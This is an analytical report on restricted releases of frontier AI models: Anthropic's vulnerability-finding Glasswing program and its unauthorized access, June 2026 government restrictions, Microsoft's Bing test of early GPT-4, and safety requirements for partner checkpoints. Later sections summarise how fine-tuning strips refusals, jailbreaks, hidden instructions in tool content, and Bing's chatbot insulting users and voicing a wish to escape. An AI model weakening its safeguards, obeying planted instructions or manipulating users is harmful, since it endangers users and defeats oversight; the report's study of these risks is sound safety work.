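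Attackers have made little use of the flaws so far. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracked 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and found that attackers had exploited two. VulnCheck, which sells tools for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first, treats this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But attackers exploit only about one in a hundred of all vulnerabilities. A successful head start for defenders would also keep the number low, because they would have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

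### Fixing them in time

Fixing flaws has gone much more slowly than finding them, at least in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for this part of the work on a dashboard.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
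| Reported to maintainers, with or without that review | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The model can search thousands of files overnight, but people still have to reproduce each flaw, judge it, write it up and design a repair. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic also added to their work by reporting some flaws more than once. According to its *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic removed many of these duplicates from its November totals.

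The dashboard showed 421 patches in early September, so maintainers were adding roughly 100 a month. At that pace, the remaining 4,458 reports would take more than three and a half years to patch. The estimate is rough because maintainers will choose not to fix some of these flaws and Anthropic doesn't hear about every repair. The number of patches is also in dispute. VulnCheck counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, Anthropic's public list of individual findings, and Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in September.

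A patch also protects only people who install it. Attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't updated.

Partners that own their code should do better, because their staff can repair it without waiting for a volunteer. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck's count leaves out any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products. That is a fair criticism, but fewer than half of the partners that answered Anthropic's survey disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

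How much time defenders gained is also uncertain. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June, 63 days after Glasswing began. By convention, maintainers get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, so a flaw reported on the first day could still have been unfixed. But Fable's filters were meant to stop attackers from using its full abilities. The more important deadline is the arrival of a comparable model without good filters. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

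Anthropic has since tried to speed up repairs. In August it announced $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software. The credits will pay for AI use but not directly for maintainers' time. It also plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline may get well-staffed companies to fix flaws faster, but it could expose users of projects whose maintainers already can't keep up.

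### Keeping the model from leaking

The third premise failed on the first day. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group on a private Discord channel reached Mythos Preview by guessing its web address. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group based its guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier stolen from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group still had access about two weeks later.

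The known harm was small. The group reportedly launched no cyberattacks, and Anthropic found no evidence that the intrusion had affected its core systems. The group could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still revoke the group's access. Stricter vetting of Glasswing's members would not have prevented the intrusion, because the group got in through a contractor.

Each additional partner gives outsiders another possible way to reach the model. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of letting an outsider use it, the chance that at least one does is about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200, roughly the number after the June expansion. More partners can also repair more software, so the added risk is a reason to give priority to those that can fix the most.

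The findings can leak too, and a thief who had them could exploit the flaws without the model. In May, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers.

### Is a limited preview testing or release?

Giving chosen partners early access to a model predates Mythos. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it with partners, partly to study the effects of each stage. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* page similarly calls Mythos Preview a "gated research preview", and it also lists the model's prices and three cloud services that carry it.

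Partners used Mythos Preview for real work from the start. At one bank, it helped detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, where a mistake could have cost a customer money. A limited preview is therefore better understood as a small release. The June executive order also treats it as one, since it counts the government's 30 days back from the date other trusted partners get the model.

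A developer can still learn some things from a preview, such as how often the model raises false alarms, but it learns little about misuse because it chose partners who were unlikely to misuse the model. Anthropic had to test Fable 5's filters separately, with thousands of hours of red teaming by governments, private organisations and its own staff. A developer should therefore finish its main safety tests before the first partner starts work, and should not treat a preview without incidents as evidence that unvetted users can safely use the model.

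### The restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5.21 pm on 12 June, it received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

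Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the directive unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case of export controls being used this way. The government did not publish the directive's text, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026).

Anthropic believed that officials were worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and also found no risk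 that other public models didn't also pose. Officials may have had better evidence, but they didn't make it public.

Washenko (2026) reported on 25 June in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers* that OpenAI's next model would face restrictions too, and OpenAI confirmed this the next day. O'Brien (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the administration had so far approved about 20 customers for GPT-5.6 Sol, none of which OpenAI named.

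OpenAI complied but said that this kind of government process should not "become the long-term default". It called the restriction a temporary step and expected to make the model more widely available in the coming weeks.

Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said the government had lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline even though it has more filters than Mythos. The public can use Fable, so its safety depends on those filters, and officials apparently thought users could get past them. They could rely partly on knowing who was using Mythos.

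The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both models on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, with the government's approval.

On 21 August, Anthropic then opened Mythos 5 to business customers through Claude Security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, which a person must approve, but they can't give the model their own instructions. On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, through which any security team can apply to use its strongest models directly.

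### Should developers or officials choose the partners?

Developers know best what their model can do and what skills a partner needs to use it well. Officials may know things a company can't, such as which applicants foreign spies have already infiltrated. Neither kind of knowledge is enough to identify the software most in need of repair, since a small, little-known library may be part of thousands of products. CISA's late access suggests that the government was not well prepared to direct the work in spring 2026.

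A developer could favour its business partners when choosing who gets early access. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all launch partners, and all three sell Claude through their cloud services. Amazon is also a major backer of Anthropic. Any sensible list would include these companies because they run so much of the world's software, but that reason would be less convincing for a smaller business partner.

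Officials have political reasons to favour some companies over others. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. No public evidence shows that this dispute influenced the June directive, but the secrecy makes it hard to rule out. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the administration was choosing customers with no law, process or oversight.

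Whoever chooses the partners also gives them a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products and had Mythos Preview from the start, while many of their competitors did not. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. The developer can benefit too, because a partner that builds its security work around free credits may later become a paying customer. RUSI warns that trusted status itself can be worth money. An official choosing the partners would have less to gain from these sales, but companies could still lobby for a place.

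The June directive was the harshest on foreigners. It would have denied access to a Canadian engineer repairing American software in California while allowing it for any American customer. Anthropic's June expansion had included foreign organisations, which makes more sense when companies everywhere run the same programs. RUSI argues that sudden exclusion will encourage other countries to build their own models or adopt downloadable Chinese ones. Those models would lack American filters and monitoring, so a ban meant to keep foreigners from using a capability could leave the United States with less control over its use.

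Whether a developer or an official chooses the partners, small organisations are likely to be overlooked unless somebody invites applications. Tools like Claude Security reduce this problem by giving a hospital, for example, security fixes without access to the model itself. Specialists who need to write their own tests would still need direct access.

Developers seem better placed to decide routine admissions, provided they follow published rules. Officials could have a fixed period to object to an applicant on security grounds, and an outside body could hear appeals against the decisions of either. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organisation, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over this kind of work. The appeals body would need access to secret evidence to review officials' objections, and it would slow down difficult cases.

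### What published admission criteria would need to contain

RUSI asks who sets the levels of access, what published criteria they use, and what a rejected applicant can do. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) answers much of this for the company's own models.

| Level | Work allowed | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
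| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test security | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None set |

Applicants must prove their identity and describe their work, and those seeking higher levels of access must provide more evidence. A small security-testing firm without formal accreditation can still qualify for Red Team Access if it is at least a year old, has two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

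These checks have to be good, because the filters block little once an applicant reaches the second level, Red Team Access. Todd reports Anthropic's results on a test of multi-stage cyberattacks. The filters blocked every attempt with the generally available model and 46 of 50 attempts with Defense Access. They blocked none with Red Team Access, and the model completed 34 of the 50 attacks, as many as it did with no safeguards.

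Fair criteria would also have to define which needs qualify. Anthropic's estimate that an attack could affect 100 million people is a useful start, but a published rule should specify how to count people who depend on a program indirectly. Otherwise, large companies will be able to show their importance more easily than the volunteers whose code they use.

Applicants should have to show that they can fix the flaws they find. Anthropic asks mainly about identity, skill and security, which matter for preventing misuse, but the slow repair of open-source software suggests that being able to fix flaws matters just as much. Partners could then report how many flaws they had found and fixed, without identifying any that were still open. These reports would also provide the evidence on the second premise that was missing from Glasswing's survey.

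Rejected applicants need to know why they were rejected and be able to appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the decision. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days. It can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Immediate suspension is sensible when someone is using an account to attack others, but in less urgent cases defenders should get notice first, because losing the model halfway through a repair could leave systems exposed.

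The criteria should specify whether foreign organisations and foreign employees of American ones can qualify, and on what grounds officials may object. Developers should also name publicly any partners with whom they have large commercial ties. They could keep other partners' names private where publicity would make those partners targets.

Publishing all this would help some impostors prepare better applications. A developer can limit that risk by publishing what applicants must prove while keeping some of its verification methods secret. Similarly, banks tell customers which documents they need to open an account but don't explain how they detect forgeries.

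## Bing and GPT-4: a product built on an unreleased model

In 2022, Microsoft's Bing search engine gave some users in India answers from an early version of GPT-4. Unlike members of a programme like Glasswing, these users almost certainly did not know that they were using an unreleased model. A few months later, Microsoft launched a public chatbot on GPT-4, again before OpenAI had released the model. Microsoft has confirmed the central facts of both episodes, but much of what happened inside the two companies is known only from former staff and press reports.

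| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Microsoft starts testing a chatbot in India, code-named Sydney, on older models | Microsoft's statements in 2023 |
| 2021 | Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint safety review | Microsoft's policy paper of 2023 |
| Summer 2022 | OpenAI shares its next model with Microsoft | Microsoft's blog |
| Later in 2022 | Bing uses an early GPT-4 for some answers in India | Microsoft's admission in 2024, which gave no exact dates |
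| 23 November 2022 | A user in India complains about Sydney | A post on Microsoft's forum; the model involved is unknown |
| February 2023 | Microsoft launches Bing Chat on an early GPT-4 | Microsoft's confirmation in March 2023 |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | OpenAI's announcement |

### What users in India reported

On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it apparently replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resembled those other users saw after the launch. Gupta had provoked the chatbot somewhat by swearing at it and threatening it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled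 out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*.

The same thread contains a second exchange, from 5 December, which Futurism also could not verify. In it, the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter and accused the user of spreading disinformation for saying that Elon Musk owned it.

Semafor reported that a Microsoft representative answering questions on the forum didn't understand Gupta's post and asked whether it was about Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Bing, later wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

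Nobody has established which model wrote the replies described in these complaints, so they may not be the first public reports of GPT-4's behavior. Sydney had run on older models for two years, and GPT-4 supplied only some of the answers in Microsoft's test. The complaints are better evidence of how Microsoft handled warnings about its chatbot than of how GPT-4 behaved.

### The launch and the repairs

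Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group in early February 2023. Users soon got insulting, dishonest and sulky replies. In one long conversation, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that it wanted to escape the search engine.

Jordi Ribas, who ran search at Microsoft, said that very long sessions could confuse the model and produce "a tone that we did not intend". Microsoft limited conversations to five turns but soon began to relax the limit. Bing also started ending conversations when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney. Less than a week after these fixes, Microsoft extended the chatbot to phones, as the Associated Press reported in *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing* (2023).

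The public learned only in mid-March which model the new Bing had been using. After OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that anyone who had tried the new Bing in the previous five weeks had used an early version of the model, according to Fortune (2023).

*OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (Dixit, 2023) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's staff had warned Microsoft about the risks of launching a chatbot on the unreleased model too early, because it would be hard to limit inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft went ahead, and it took several months of work before people could hold long conversations with Bing without unexpected outbursts. The companies were also competing. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November with only a few weeks' notice to Microsoft, which was preparing its own chatbot.

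Microsoft's executives defended the decision to learn from the public. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) quotes Yusuf Mehdi, who headed consumer marketing, making a similar argument to Axios. The Center itself argues that companies should keep products in the lab until they have fully tested them and made them safe.

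Taken literally, the Center's rule would prevent any launch, because testing is never complete. But Scott's defence is weak in this case because, even if a laboratory might have missed the behaviour, a user had described something similar on Microsoft's own forum eleven weeks before the launch.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI already had a procedure that should have covered both episodes. *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a paper for the British government's 2023 AI summit, described a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed models for safety and alignment before release. The companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, either before a model's first release or before its use in a product. Staff documented for the board how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately.

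The paper cited GPT-4 as a model that had gone through the board's process. But in a June 2024 New York Times article, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said he had been told that Microsoft tested the new Bing in India without the board's approval. The board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, he said, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely.

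Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this. In the first version of the article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, he said that the Indian tests did not use GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He added that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the board approved it.

Shaw reversed the denial after the article appeared. He told Roose (2024) that "after more research" Microsoft had found that Bing ran a "small flight", a test on a limited share of users, in which some answers came from an "early version" of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later. The reversal settles the main dispute in Kokotajlo's favour. It also suggests that, about a year and a half after the test, Microsoft could not easily tell which model its users had been given.

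Microsoft has not said how many people were in the test or what the board considered when it gave its approval. The approval came too late to protect anyone who had already used the model.

### What OpenAI's directors knew

The New Yorker returned to the Indian test in April 2026, in an investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) summarises the investigation's wider case against him. According to the passage on India, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, an employee asked Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, whether she knew about "the breach" in India as she was leaving a board meeting. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said the matter was "kind of completely ignored".

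Other accounts agree that Altman did not tell the directors. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. It adds that Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, the Indian test was among the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman briefly in 2023.

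Toner has said that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes on several occasions, so they couldn't judge how well those processes worked. OpenAI told Fortune (2024) that it was disappointed she kept revisiting the subject, and pointed to an independent review of Altman's dismissal.

Microsoft had admitted the test by August 2024, when Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan cited the admission in a letter to Altman. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* wrongly says Microsoft confirmed it only after the New Yorker's investigation. The article also says OpenAI had advised against the Indian test. That may be true, but the Wall Street Journal's report linked OpenAI's warnings to the February launch, and Madhyamam may have confused the two.

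In their letter, Warren and Trahan (2024) asked OpenAI what level of capability triggered a review and whether any product could bypass one. These were good questions, because a company can easily argue that a model doesn't need review when outsiders can't see the threshold. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, has since said that Altman was not truthful about whether a new model needed the board's review. She said this in a deposition played to jurors in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

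### How much safety training the model had

Neither company appears to have published how much safety training the versions in Bing had received. Microsoft called both versions "early", which is too vague to settle the question. Several versions of GPT-4 existed by then, including the "non-safety" one that OpenAI gave to some of its expert testers.

OpenAI finished GPT-4's initial training in August 2022 and spent about six months making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. If Microsoft was using OpenAI's latest checkpoint, the test in India came partway through that work and the February launch came near the end. But Microsoft may have kept building on the version it received in the summer.

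Some observers guessed that Microsoft trained the base model into a chatbot itself, because it got the model at about the time initial training ended and Bing repeated itself in the way base models often do. Microsoft could have done so at least by mid-2023, when a few of its teams had access to the weights of OpenAI's models, according to the Wall Street Journal report carried by Lokmat Times. This remains a guess, because a model with plenty of safety training can also start repeating itself in a long conversation, and Microsoft says it tested the underlying model with OpenAI before testing Bing.

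Bing's instructions are another possible cause. Microsoft wrote a long set of them to shape the chatbot's behaviour, and they may have worked badly once a conversation had gone on for an hour. Microsoft first responded by shortening conversations. That fits this explanation but doesn't rule out poor training, since a poorly trained model might also behave well for five turns and fail at thirty. Microsoft or OpenAI could have tested which explanation was right by giving the finished GPT-4 Bing's instructions and running it through the same long conversations. If they did, they have not published the result.

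### Which rule would have prevented the harm

The known harm was modest. The chatbot insulted and unsettled people and gave them false information, but none of these accounts describes a serious injury. The same procedural failures would matter much more with a model that could break into computer systems. The procedure failed at different points in India and in February, so one rule would probably not have prevented both failures.

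A board with veto power would have stopped the Indian test, or at least delayed it until someone had reviewed the model. A promise to consult the board was not enough, because OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers and Microsoft could put one into Bing without asking again. The companies could have technically blocked products from connecting to a checkpoint until the board had approved it. But a veto would probably not have prevented the February launch, which by Microsoft's account had passed a review.

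**Tests of long conversations** would have been more useful in February. Microsoft says it did several rounds of red teaming before the launch, including some by people acting as ordinary users. The testers either did not talk to the chatbot for long enough or did not persuade anybody to act on what they saw. Even a thousand five-turn conversations would not reveal a fault that appears at turn fifteen. If Microsoft could not test longer conversations, it could have launched with the five-turn limit that it imposed a few days later.

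Testers would have known where to look if they had paid attention to early complaints. Anyone at Microsoft who had read Gupta's post could have tried the same provocation on the February version, whichever model had written the original replies. This is easy to say in hindsight, since Microsoft receives a great many complaints and this was one thread. Still, Parakhin's belief that there had been no such feedback suggests that Microsoft had no reliable way of getting reports from a test to the people in charge of it.

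Informed users would have received the same rude answers, but they could have declined to take part, and those who took part would have known that strange replies were worth reporting. The forum representative also needed the information.

The effect of requiring **finished training** is the hardest to assess. Waiting for OpenAI to release GPT-4 would have delayed Microsoft by about five weeks while it was racing Google. The delay would have helped if the checkpoint lacked safety training. But if Bing's instructions or Microsoft's own training caused the problems, the finished model might have behaved just as badly.

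For the February launch, Microsoft would probably have gained most from following up the Indian complaints with long test conversations, which might have taken a few days. For India, the more important rule is that a small test on the public needs approval before it starts. Microsoft's policy of gradual release is sensible, but each stage is useful only if somebody collects the results and can stop the next one.

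### Later partner launches

Microsoft was more careful with xAI's Grok 4 in August 2025. Its red team reportedly found the results of safety tests "ugly", and the company offered the model on Azure, its cloud service, as a private preview for selected customers instead of a full launch. *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025) takes this account from The Verge and contrasts the preview with Microsoft's unusually quick adoption of DeepSeek's R1 earlier that year. Microsoft's own tests changed the Grok 4 launch, as should have happened with Bing. The comparison is imperfect because xAI had already released Grok 4, so Microsoft could not have been the first to expose the public to it.

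The GPT-5.6 preview of June 2026 is closer in one respect, since the customers knew they had an unreleased model. But according to Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026), Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". Approving a company does not show how the model will behave in a long conversation with one of that company's users.

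## What a checkpoint should pass before a partner's customers use it

Microsoft built Bing Chat on an early GPT-4, and the chatbot's insults reached people outside the company only when the public started talking to it. A partner can therefore begin work before a model is finished and fully tested. It makes sense to set separate requirements for three stages: engineers building in private, a trial with users who know the model is unreleased, and a public product.

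While a partner is building a product privately, the people who see a bad answer are paid to notice it. This protection disappears if the prototype is connected to real data or systems. An agent with access to a live customer database can delete records before any customer has used the product, so engineers should use invented data and copies of their systems. Unlike trial users, users of a public product have not accepted any risk, and some will be children or people in distress.

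| Requirement | Private building | Trial with informed users | Public product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | May be unfinished, if the engineers know what is missing | Complete | Complete, with no untested changes since |
| Dangerous capabilities | Quick tests | Full measurement | Full measurement, updated if the partner adds tools or training |
| Safeguards | Standard filters and activity logs | Attacked by a red team, with serious faults repaired | Attacked again inside the partner's product, with repairs retested |
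| Outside findings | Not needed | Preliminary findings on serious risks | Full findings, with the developer's written answers |
| Safety case | A short plan for containing the prototype | Approved for a trial of fixed size and length | Approved for this product by someone who can refuse |

No developer's current rules match these recommendations, which assume that the model isn't too dangerous for an ordinary engineer to have. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Someone at a partner company could do serious harm with such a model even if no customer ever used it, so a developer should run quick capability tests before giving anyone a checkpoint. If the results look like Astra's, the private stage needs the full measurement and the tested safeguards too.

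### What each requirement catches, misses and costs

Finished safety training deals with the most common problem, an ordinary user making an ordinary harmful request. The partner has to do little except wait, since the developer has to do the training anyway. But "finished" is hard to check, because post-training has no natural end and developers keep adjusting a model before and after launch. A partner would do better to ask for a test result, such as evidence that the checkpoint refuses the same harmful requests at least as reliably as the developer's current public model. A checkpoint that passes may still fail against a skilled attacker or in a long conversation.

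Capability measurements show how much damage a model could do if its refusals failed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the highest-capability settings and the best available scaffold. It treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to make the model do dangerous work. The tests can be expensive, sometimes involving experiments in a biology laboratory, but a developer can run them once and share the results with every partner.

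The main limit of these tests is their scope. OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, by which it means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. An assistant that tells a customer to take the wrong dose of a medicine could pass all of them.

Red teams find requests that filters should stop but miss, though they can't show that no others exist. Changing a filter to fix a fault leaves the model as it was, but fixing it through more training creates a new checkpoint, and earlier test results are weaker evidence about that checkpoint. Safeguards also cost money for as long as the product runs. The monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 had a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

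Outside evaluators can find faults that the developer missed or preferred not to look for, but they need weeks to do so and usually test the developer's configuration rather than the partner's. The developer can also ignore their report. Requiring the developer to answer each serious finding in writing before launch adds a few days and gives the partner those answers to review.

A safety case brings all this evidence together, so it can expose gaps that no single test would. A reviewer might notice that the red team attacked the model with filters on, while the partner plans to switch one off. But a safety case is unreliable if its assumptions are wrong, and a company can fill in the paperwork without thinking hard about them.

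Developers can't yet write very rigorous safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than an aircraft's or a nuclear plant's. OpenAI still wants structured safety documents before continuing any of its largest reinforcement learning runs. A partner could write a few pages on what might go wrong, why it probably won't, and which changes would invalidate the argument.

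### The argument for testing the partner's version

The case for separate tests rests on two premises:

1. A test result is evidence about the configuration that was tested.
2. A partner changes how that configuration behaves when it adds instructions, tools or further training.

It follows that the partner's final configuration needs tests of its own.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise, but people can reasonably disagree about how far a test result still applies after a partner makes changes. A partner that changes only the colour of the chat window doesn't need new tests. If a developer could show that a larger kind of change never affected safety, partners could make that change without new tests too. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well anyone can predict the effects of a partner's changes.

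Under OpenAI's framework, if a model could help a malicious user cause severe harm, the company may argue that the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks, that monitors will catch misuse in time, or that the people with access won't misuse it. A partner can undermine all of these arguments. The partner's training may weaken the model's refusals. If the partner strips out users' identities before passing on their requests, the developer can't tell whether fifty suspicious questions came from one person or fifty. Vetting the partner also doesn't show whether its customers will misuse the model.

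Ordinary mistakes can do more harm when a model has tools. A model that misreads a request in a chat writes a useless paragraph, but one with a payment tool can send money to the wrong account. Tools that read web pages or emails also expose the model to instructions that attackers have hidden in that content. Testing the model without its tools will not cover either problem.

### How further training weakens refusals

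The best evidence for the second premise comes from fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. They then gave the model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade its answers. The share that received the worst grade rose from 1.8% before fine-tuning to 88.8% after.

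Training on everyday data can also make a model less safe, which matters because most partners would never train a model on harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues trained a model on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced this kind of damage but did not fully prevent it.

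More recent experiments have found that the damage can spread well beyond the subject of the training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The trained model then gave malicious or disturbing answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The researchers had picked those questions to show the effect, which was weaker on a wider set. The trained model still refused many openly harmful requests, so a partner that tested only refusals might have missed the problem.

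In *GRP-Obliteration* (2026), Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft used reinforcement learning to reward an open-weight OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, for complying with a single prompt, a request for a fake news article that could cause panic. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 13% to 93% across 44 categories.

Russinovich's team was trying to break the model, which a partner normally isn't. The models in all these experiments were also older or much smaller than the ones partners get now, and a developer that offers fine-tuning can screen the training data. The experiments therefore don't show how much the refusals of a partner's model will weaken. But they do show that refusals can weaken even when the dataset is small or looks harmless, so neither is a good reason to skip the check.

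Checking takes fairly little effort. A partner can send the same harmful requests to the model before and after its training and compare the results. If the original model answers 1% of them badly, about 800 requests per version would give the partner an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to 1.5% just as reliably would take about 7,700 requests per version. Software can send and grade that many in an afternoon, although people should check some of the grades.

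### An example with three checkpoints

Suppose a pharmacy chain is building an assistant that answers questions about medicines and places repeat orders. The developer gives the chain a checkpoint in June, and the chain trains it further on 20,000 past customer conversations.

In July, outside evaluators test a newer checkpoint, along with a helpful-only version of it. They find no useful help towards a biological weapon and few harmful answers, but they also find a jailbreak, a long role-play that gets the model to explain how to forge a prescription. The developer trains the model to resist the role-play and releases the resulting checkpoint in August. All three checkpoints have the same public name, and the pharmacy wants to launch on release day with the version it built in June.

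| July finding | Pharmacy's version of the June checkpoint | August release |
|---|---|---|
| No useful help towards a biological weapon | Probably applies; run quick capability tests | Probably applies if quick tests show no rise |
| Few harmful answers | Doesn't apply; repeat the tests in full | Applies in part; repeat the automated tests |
| Role-play jailbreak | Assume it works | Test the repair with several variations |
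| Filters stop most attacks | Applies if the same filters see all the traffic; test a sample | Applies if the filters haven't changed |
| Wrong doses, mistaken orders and long conversations not tested | The pharmacy must test these | The pharmacy must test these if it switches |

The July capability result is fairly good evidence about the June checkpoint, which had less training. Training that improves one skill can damage another, but a large drop in weapons knowledge between June and July would be surprising. The pharmacy's conversations are also unlikely to have taught the model any virology. The low rate of harmful answers in July is poor evidence about the pharmacy's model, because the June checkpoint had less safety training and the pharmacy then retrained it.

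The July jailbreak is a strong reason to suspect that the June checkpoint has the same fault, though a clean result in July would not have been much reason to trust the June checkpoint. If the developer describes the repaired jailbreak in its system card, attackers will know what to try on the pharmacy's assistant, which never got the repair. A new filter could have protected both versions, but only if the pharmacy's traffic passed through it.

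The pharmacy should move to the August checkpoint. It would have to repeat its training and tests, but it could reuse the conversations, the ordering tool and the test questions. The automated tests might take a day, and pharmacists would need perhaps a week or two to read several hundred answers about doses and drug interactions. The developer could shorten the wait by giving the pharmacy a near-final checkpoint two weeks before release and telling it about every later change.

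Keeping the July checkpoint available would also help. Charnock and colleagues favour lasting access to a model after newer versions replace it, so that other researchers can repeat earlier tests. If the pharmacy's assistant started giving worse answers after the switch, the pharmacy could run the same questions on the July and August checkpoints to find out whether the developer's training or its own was responsible.

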